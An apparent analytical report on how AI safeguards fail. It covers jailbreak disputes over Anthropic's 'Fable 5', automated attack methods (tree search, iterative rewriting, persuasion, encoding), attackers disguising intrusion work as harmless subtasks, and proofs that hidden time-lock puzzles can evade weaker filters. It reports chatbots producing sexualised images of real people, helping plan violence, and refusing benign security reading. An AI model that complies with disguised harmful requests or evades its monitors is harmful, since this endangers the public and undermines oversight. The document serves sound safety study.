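Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak was demanding. In a footnote to the launch post, it said such a jailbreak lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. An attack that works on single questions but fails on long tasks does not qualify. The jailbreak from the first few hours might already have qualified under the looser definition in AISI's Trends Report, depending on how many kinds of request it covered.

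### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Anthropic gave two accounts of Amazon's finding. On 12 June, it said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model identified a small number of minor software flaws, all already known. On 30 June, after more than two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

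Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its most powerful models, and had only got past the safety margin, where safeguards block requests that are probably harmless.

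This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't have got elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique could do. Officials would have wanted to know whether the same method could make Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could find. Repeating the report's easy examples on weaker models doesn't test that. Anthropic has said that the technique did not uncover such flaws, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

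The exploit demonstration is also harder to dismiss than the rest. In a July post, Anthropic listed what Fable 5's filters should block. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is in its low-risk category, which the filters block only in part, as a precaution, while exploit development is in a high-risk category that they should block. The demonstration looks like the kind of output the filters were supposed to stop, even though it posed little danger, since Haiku 4.5 could match it.

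Amazon had conflicting commercial interests, since it sells Claude through its cloud service and also makes competing models. The government's technical reasoning is much harder to assess because its letter apparently included none.

### The return

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

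Anthropic says the new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Someone who kept trying would probably get an answer eventually, but Anthropic says such answers lack the detail an attacker would need. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Security researchers had already complained about this problem at launch. One at IBM said Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post that touched on cybersecurity.

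Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had worried other officials enough to restrict the model. These positions are compatible, because a filter can be much better than any before it and still not satisfy someone who wants it never to fail.

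Alongside the return, Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the evaluators. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. It opened a programme through which outsiders can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

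These promises concern the US government. In September, Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI had come closer to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 than any other tester Anthropic mentioned at launch, so its absence left a gap in the evidence about the next version.

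### The HackAgent study

Outside the dispute with the government, the most detailed published test comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used a program called HackAgent to attack Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and later Fable 5.1. Franco's laboratory built HackAgent, so it has an interest in showing that the program works, although the software is free and open source. The study had no connection with Anthropic.

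The program started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity and child safety to copyright and medical advice. An uncensored open-weight model played the attacker, and the attacks fell into four broad classes:

- **Tree search** tries many versions of a request and develops the most promising.
- **Iterative rewriting** revises a request after each refusal.
- **Persuasion** reframes the request once, without using any feedback.
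- **Static disguise** applies fixed changes, such as encoding the text.

A scoring model first flagged answers that looked harmful. Five AI models from five companies other than Anthropic then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak if at least four agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not tested |
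| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is fair in the sense that someone who automates thousands of varied requests will keep getting harmful answers, as the program did when it obtained 620 from Fable 5. But an attacker can't count on getting a particular answer, since tree search, the most successful attack on Fable 5, failed on about 95% of requests.

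The results also vary widely by subject. Across tree search and persuasion, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to only four of about 1,450 cybersecurity attempts (0.28%), compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. The study is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claims about cybersecurity, the subject of the June dispute. Fable 5 did much worse on child safety, where tree search succeeded on 10.2% of requests, and on misinformation, where the combined rate was 21.7%.

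That pattern fits the safeguards Anthropic had built. Its new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but not misinformation. In its system card, Anthropic also acknowledged "room for improvement in some areas of child safety", and said it had largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions in its own chat product. Franco attacked the model through a programming interface, where a business building its own product would have to write its own instructions.

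### Is a blank reply a success for the safeguards?

Fable 5 gave no answer to 43.9% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 9.74% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.13% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from declining to reply more often.

That advantage is real for someone deciding whether to deploy the product, because safeguards are meant to block attacks. The adjusted figures are more useful for judging what happens after an attack gets past the filters or the model's first refusal. They also raise the possibility that Fable 5 blocks too much, which this study can't test because it included no harmless requests. Franco does not separate blocks by Anthropic's filters from other causes of an empty reply.

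The choice of judges and the way their votes were counted also affected the results. Fable 5's combined failure rate would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five had needed to agree. Fable 5 ranked first among the three models under every rule, so its ranking is better supported than any single percentage. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one of them confirmed at least 99% of the flagged answers, so in practice a single vote decided the outcome.

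The panel could only remove false alarms, because it never saw the harmful answers that the first scoring model had missed. The true rates of harmful answers may therefore be higher. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

Fable 5.1's results suggest that newer versions are not necessarily safer. Persuasion, the simplest attack Franco tried on it, succeeded 7.63% of the time, up from 0.42% for Fable 5. Franco used a different attacker model for this round, which may explain part of the increase but probably not all of it, because the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell by nearly half over the same period.

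### Other jailbreak claims

In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks from the security company 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day. From the same catalogue, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it benefits if customers believe that every model has vulnerabilities, but Hall also credits Anthropic with the improvement.

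Hall does not say what harmful help the 11 jailbreaks obtained or how 0DIN judged the answers. The jailbreaks might have produced exploit code, or something much milder on a subject the new filters did not cover.

Another claim appeared on 4 July, three days after the model's return. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) describes a researcher's thread on X about a new jailbreak, but presents the story as online rumour. The report is much weaker evidence than AISI's result, which Anthropic accepted. FAR.AI's July test doesn't settle the matter either, because it used only fixed attacks.

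### Which verdicts contradict each other?

| Evaluator and verdict | What counted as failure | Effort | Access | Harms | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public bounty: no universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that works across cyber tasks | About 1,000 hours | Through the bounty | Cyber | Anthropic |
| AISI: progress towards a universal jailbreak | Harmful answers, multi-step actions or a full attack | About two days | Final version, before launch | Cyber | AISI |
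| Amazon, in Anthropic's account: a bypass | Help that the filters should have blocked | Not given | Not given | Cyber | Amazon, then Anthropic |
| US officials, reportedly: not strong enough | Any way round the guardrails | Not given | Amazon's report, in Anthropic's account | Cyber | Officials |
| Hall: 11 jailbreaks worked | A known jailbreak that still works | First day only | Public product | Not given | 0DIN |
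| Franco: 2.72% of attempts worked | A harmful answer to any request | 15,652 automated attempts | Programming interface | Ten categories | Five AI models |
| FAR.AI: no universal jailbreaks | An attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests | 1,500 fixed attacks | Public product | Weapons and cyber | Three AI graders |

Most of these verdicts can be true together, since a model can have no known universal jailbreak, a few narrow ones, and a 2.72% failure rate across a broad set of requests. Anthropic and AISI mostly agreed about what had happened but differed over how much a two-day result could show. Most of the failures in Franco's figures had nothing to do with hacking, so the figures are not a rebuttal of Anthropic.

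The evaluators' factual claims conflict, or at least appear to, in two cases. In one, Anthropic's unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers, while Hall says that 11 known ones worked. The two testers may have used different techniques, or the partner may have asked only about hacking while 0DIN asked about other subjects. Nobody outside 0DIN can tell whether either explanation is right without seeing Hall's requests and the answers he got.

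The sources also disagree about what caused the shutdown. Hall blames a widely shared jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, whereas Anthropic says the order followed Amazon's report. Anthropic is the better source because it spent the next two weeks reviewing that report with Amazon and the government, although it had a reason to prefer the explanation that made the order look like an overreaction.

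The dispute between Anthropic and the officials was about standards, so more testing could not have resolved it. Both sides could accept every detail of Amazon's finding and still disagree about whether a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. If the officials really wanted safeguards that nobody could circumvent, a single example was enough to show that Fable 5 fell short. Anthropic aimed to make serious jailbreaks take enough time and resources that they could be caught before anyone used them widely, and one easy but minor bypass is little evidence of whether it succeeded.

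### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic argued that governments and developers needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as they already have for ordinary software flaws. In July it published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

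1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

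Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0, because weaker public models could do everything in the report. Capability gain is a sensible thing to measure, and a public scale would have given officials and Anthropic something more specific to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed. But Anthropic proposed a scale that would probably give a very low rating to the finding that took its own model offline, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

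AISI's jailbreak would probably rate higher, because it covered exploiting flaws as well as finding them and extended to several steps. It would score low on discoverability as long as AISI kept it confidential.

Because this scale measures capability gain against other available models, a jailbreak is rated less severe once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the jailbroken model's filters are no stronger. The lower rating accurately reflects how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But if every developer rates jailbreaks this way, each can treat its own failures as minor because the others have failed too.

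The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it has no grade for most of what Franco found, such as harmful answers about child safety or misinformation. Similar criteria could work for biology but fit some other harms poorly. For example, a model that produces sexual material involving children has failed seriously even if the user could have got it elsewhere.

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in its programme for cyber defenders. It said the government had also given feedback, but it did not announce in the July draft that CAISI, AISI or another developer had adopted the scale. The Frontier Model Forum's grading proposal uses similar criteria. Anthropic linked to its draft in the system card for Mythos 5.1 in September.

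## What harm has got past safeguards outside tests?

In the last days of 2025, users of the chatbot Grok began making huge numbers of sexualised images of real people without needing a jailbreak. Anyone could ask Grok's public account on the social network X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

### Grok's images of real people

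Use of the image tool rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controlled X and Grok's maker, xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted about 4.4 million images, roughly 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports two estimates of how many of the images Grok made were sexual. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, classed about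 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. That implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

CCDH's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count was so small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even the low estimate is a very bad failure for a company that professed "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation.

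Grok's safeguards seem to have been thin from the start. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

X restricted image-making on Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January, and a week later it blocked images of real people in revealing clothing. Fewer such images were then posted publicly. But the block did not cover Grok's own app and website, so nine Reuters reporters tested whether the chatbot would still make sexualised images. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and often told Grok that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when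 told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The fall could be due to chance.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. These refusals suggest that xAI could have prevented most of the harm with methods its competitors already used. They do not show that the competitors' image safeguards were strong, because the reporters made their purpose obvious and Mindgard's researchers later got sexual images from ChatGPT with a less direct prompt. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the Grok platform.

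### Slow regulators and a new ban

Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after X announced its restrictions. In the US, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating them.

The two largest investigations have taken much longer. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British regulator opened its case on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, because X had fixed a separate flaw that let some unverified accounts see pornography. The European Commission opened its case two weeks after Ofcom. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says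 the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December.

Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can't put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material. Regulators will have to decide how often an "adequate" safeguard may fail. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer while existing ones go unenforced. Her point is fair for X, which already had duties under the Digital Services Act, but that law would not cover a small company selling a nudification app.

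### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on

Grok complied with obvious requests, but safeguards can also fail people in distress who may never make a forbidden request. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. When someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT might give them a suicide hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also said that its filters had let some content through because they underestimated how serious it was.

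These two faults make each other worse, because a filter that gives too little weight to earlier messages may classify a message late in a long conversation as mild.

OpenAI described a partial fix in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time, even when the person starts a new conversation. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in difficult test cases based on long single conversations.

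Those gains are apparently relative, and OpenAI gave no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, which would leave 70 failures in every 100 difficult cases, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026) measured how often chatbots failed in simulated conversations with adolescents. The simulated teenagers differed in how much they disclosed, whether they accepted help and whether they pushed back when the chatbot set a limit. Across all applicable safety criteria, chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without special instructions and 24.9% with a prompt written for teenage users. When the risk of suicide was only implied, they still failed to respond to it 52% of the time. Pushback also led to more failures on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse.

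A failure in this study could mean only that a chatbot missed a hint, which is much less serious than giving instructions for self-harm. The teenagers were also simulated. Still, a real teenager is quite likely to hint at suicidal thoughts or argue with a refusal, and neither takes any skill.

According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most earlier tests used a single scripted message, and their results were mixed. In one study of 29 chatbots, most offered emergency contacts but often got the details wrong. Another found that chatbots sometimes offered crisis resources in lower-risk cases and missed more obvious high-risk ones. In a third, only 4% of answers contained evidence-based suicide-prevention content, perhaps because developers had made the chatbots too cautious. Too much caution can do harm here that it doesn't do with questions about weapons, since a chatbot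 that ends the conversation may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to.

Even a long test conversation may be too short to reveal some harms. The clinicians' article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Sometimes no single reply looks unsafe, so an output filter would have nothing to block.

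### Planning violence

CCDH and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025 by posing as users who seemed to be planning school shootings, assassinations and attacks on religious targets. The accounts belonged to fictional 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten regularly helped. ASIS, a professional body for security managers, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of the attack.

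Gizmodo thought the test looked limited in its scope and statistical rigour. Some of the help was also information anyone can look up, such as maps of a school campus. But the users had made their intentions fairly clear, and the chatbots failed to connect the requests with that context, a failure similar to one OpenAI had described for self-harm. In seven cases, Character.AI went further and actively encouraged violence.

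In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured at least 25 at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in Canada, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Months earlier, OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account for use linked to possible violence. They banned the account but did not alert the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

In this case, monitoring identified the right person and the account was banned, but the only people who could have physically intervened did not hear about it. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it might refer a user to the police if human reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A high threshold keeps many people who would never hurt anyone from being reported. If one flagged user in 10,000 went on to attack someone, reporting every flagged user would send the police 9,999 false alarms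 for each true one. But requiring an imminent threat will miss attackers who are still months from acting.

### State-backed hackers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of deliberate misuse in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

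Claude's refusal training forced the hackers to disguise what they were doing. They split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless and pretended to work for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. This got Claude to do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each campaign. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attacks. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

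Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring ended the campaign, but only after some break-ins had happened. Anthropic is the main source for all of this, including the 80% to 90% figure. It sells coding agents, so it has some interest in both alarming and reassuring accounts of the campaign.

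### Two influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who was behind it, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media got little attention.

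Safeguards that check individual requests were poorly suited to stopping either campaign. A request to write a news article in the voice of a reporter is normal, and nothing in it reveals that the reporter does not exist. Detecting such campaigns requires examining accounts, the links between them, and what happens to the text after it leaves the chatbot. OpenAI banned the operators from its service, but only after the articles had run.

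Timm and colleagues cite reports of lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings, and of terrorist groups that used them for help in combat and daily operations. Such reports show that dangerous people use these models, but it is often unclear how much the models helped.

### Does a jailbroken answer give real help?

How much the model helped matters most in biology, where turning a written answer into a weapon still takes much more work. Critics of jailbreak counts argue that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, materials and equipment, which are much harder to get than information. Published papers already contain a great deal of that information. On this view, a count of harmful answers greatly overstates the danger.

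The best evidence for the critics is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices then worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

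In UK AISI's experiment on writing viral-recovery protocols, by contrast, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of success (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Both results can be right because they concern different tasks. A model can write most of a protocol for someone, but that person must still do the lab work and may contaminate the cells even with a good protocol.

The laboratory trial's headline result is also less conclusive than it appears, because only four people in one group and five in the other finished the whole workflow. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3 for the odds ratio. This is good evidence against a 4.7-fold effect on finishing, but it can't rule out that AI doubled the odds. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of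 the internet-only group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

People who disagree reply that newer models can supply some of the missing skill. Much of what an experienced scientist adds in a laboratory is the ability to see what went wrong, and AISI has tested models on this. Every frontier model it tested in 2025 gave better troubleshooting advice than human experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish. A novice can photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what to do next, which isn't possible with a written protocol.

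The laboratory trial showed that a novice can fail even with the help of a model that scores high on troubleshooting questions. Participants had to know when to ask for help, describe the problem well and carry out the advice. But they used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about how much a model released in late 2026 could help a novice. The critics seem right that a harmful answer in 2025 still left a user far from having a weapon, but their argument gets weaker with each generation of models.

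The argument about information also applies to only some harms. Grok's users wanted an image, and they had it as soon as the model complied. In the espionage campaign, Claude Code carried out much of the attack itself, so the hackers needed less skill and time.

### How much ability does a jailbreak destroy?

Uplift studies usually measure how much a cooperative model helps. An attacker has to get past the safeguards first, and the jailbreak may make the answers worse, which is one reason AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the 92% loss of accuracy on mathematics in their study *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects so that they could check the jailbroken answers against known solutions, and all eight jailbreaks they tried reduced accuracy.

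Even a moderate loss of accuracy from a jailbreak can ruin a long procedure. If a procedure has ten steps that must all be right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole procedure is correct about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a jailbreak lowers each step's chance to 85%, the figure drops to about 20%. A novice would also struggle to tell which step is wrong, whereas an expert might notice the error and correct it. The loss of accuracy therefore protects best against novices, who would gain most from the model's help.

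Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, but this protection is unreliable because the loss depends on which jailbreak the attacker has. Some disguises used against Anthropic's filters reduce the model's ability by half or more, while AISI's universal jailbreaks reduce it very little. An attacker with several jailbreaks can compare them on harmless questions and keep the one that weakens the model least. Troubleshooting can also make up for some of the loss, because a wrong step often fails visibly and the attacker can then ask the model about it.

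### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases don't show how often safeguards fail. Calculating that would require knowing how many harmful requests people make and how many succeed, and neither number is public.

The total amount of misuse is unknown because undetected cases can't be counted. If a company bans 50 accounts for misuse and its monitoring catches half of all such accounts, another 50 escaped. If it catches 1%, another 4,950 did. The company would announce the same 50 bans in either case. Better monitoring also makes a company's record look worse, because the company has more incidents to disclose. When someone misuses an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no logs to search.

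Companies rarely publish how many harmful requests they block, so the failure rate of their safeguards usually can't be calculated. If 100 harmful requests got through, the failure rate would be 10% if people had made 1,000 such requests, but 0.01% if they had made a million.

Grok comes closest to an exception because it posted its images publicly, so outsiders could draw a random sample. But CCDH's figure of 65% is the share of posted images that were sexualised. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many sexual requests Grok had refused. After X's restrictions, people could still make such images privately on Grok's app and website, where outsiders could not sample them.

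Figures can also become less accurate as they pass from one source to another. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes about three million images as non-consensual. CCDH had classified the images by what they showed, which can't establish whether each person had consented. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is an estimate based on 101 images and uses a broader definition. Counting database entries would be even less informative, because one entry can cover three million images and another a single forged document.

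A developer could estimate its own failure rate much better by grading a random sample of its conversations, including the blocked ones. But serious failures are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 led to a serious failure, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Reviewing only the conversations the filters flagged would take far less work, but it would leave out every failure the filters missed.

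## Could a safeguard be made impossible to bypass?

US officials reportedly wanted guardrails on Fable 5 that nobody could circumvent, and presumably they also wanted the product to still work. Several research groups have tried to prove that no safeguard can block every harmful answer and still let the useful ones through. Their proofs depend on assumptions that real products only partly meet.

### Judging an answer by what it does

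A filter can easily check whether a text contains a banned phrase. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that judging a text by its meaning is a much harder kind of problem, most clearly when the text is a computer program. The paper relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves harmfully.

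The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect filter for harmful programs existed. For any calculation, someone could write a program that runs it and then does something harmful. That program would be harmful if and only if the calculation finishes, so the filter could be used to determine whether it does. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect filter can't exist.

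Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines what remains possible under these limits. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a table could in principle list the right verdict on each. Nobody could write that table out, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. But the table's size doesn't rule out a quicker way to reach the same verdicts.

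The theorem also sets no minimum for a filter's average error. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many possible texts and still almost never err on the ones people actually send, which is reassuring for ordinary use but much less so for security.

Developers can sometimes get a perfect guarantee by controlling actions instead of judging text. Suppose an agent must never make a bank transfer. A monitor that can inspect and block every action can enforce that rule exactly, without predicting what the agent's program will do. Amer and colleagues point out that this works only if the harm is a specific action the monitor can recognise. If the harm lies in the contents of a file the agent saves, the act of saving looks ordinary, and the monitor has to judge the contents.

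### Answers in code

Another proof by Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, and it counts a coded answer as harmful if the user can decode it into a harmful one.

Under those assumptions, some cipher turns a set of weapon instructions into a pasta recipe. A filter that sees only the recipe can't tell whether the user has the key to decode it. The same is true of every other harmless text, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

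In practice, the user usually has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that checks both the question and the answer can detect that request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such filters, which include Anthropic's exchange classifier. An attacker rarely knows the answer in advance, so they can't choose a code that makes it look like a recipe. Most codes would produce gibberish, which a developer could block, though this would inconvenience people who use encoded text for good reasons. Models also make mistakes when they work with encoded text. Some attacks on Anthropic's 2025 filters, for example, caused large losses of ability.

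### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want filters that use much less computing power than the main model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open.

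One kind of puzzle uses repeated squaring. Start with a number, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat *t* times. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps without knowing the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*. For example, start with 2, let *n* be 77 and square ten times. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a shortcut:

2^10 = 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2^4 = 16.

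With enormous primes and a very large *t*, the shortcut still takes moments, while everyone else has to do all the squaring.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. Language models write by choosing at random among likely words. Ball and colleagues use the puzzle's digits, which look random, to determine those choices, so the prompt reads like any other. The main model has enough computing time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time even to detect the request.

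The proof's obvious weakness is that it needs a main model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues designed their imaginary model to do this, and they admit its behaviour may be contrived. The proof rules out a general method for building a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to protect any model, including one the developer doesn't trust, but it doesn't show that any product on sale has this flaw. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. AISI has already warned of a milder version of the problem, in which a capable model may understand a language or encoding that its weaker monitor can't.

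The proof covers only filters that work from outside the model. It doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would be expensive and would itself need to be made safe. It also doesn't cover refusal training, or probes that read the model's internal activity, such as the one in Anthropic's newest filter system. Probes may still have weaknesses, but these have to be found by testing.

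Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on the model's *answers* can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This happens when the harm lies in consequences that neither the filter nor the model can check in advance, and their example is a long business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers. The result matters less for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants weapon instructions needs an answer they can read. If the harmful content is hidden in a puzzle that no filter can solve in time, the attacker probably can't solve it either.

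### Harmful projects split into harmless parts

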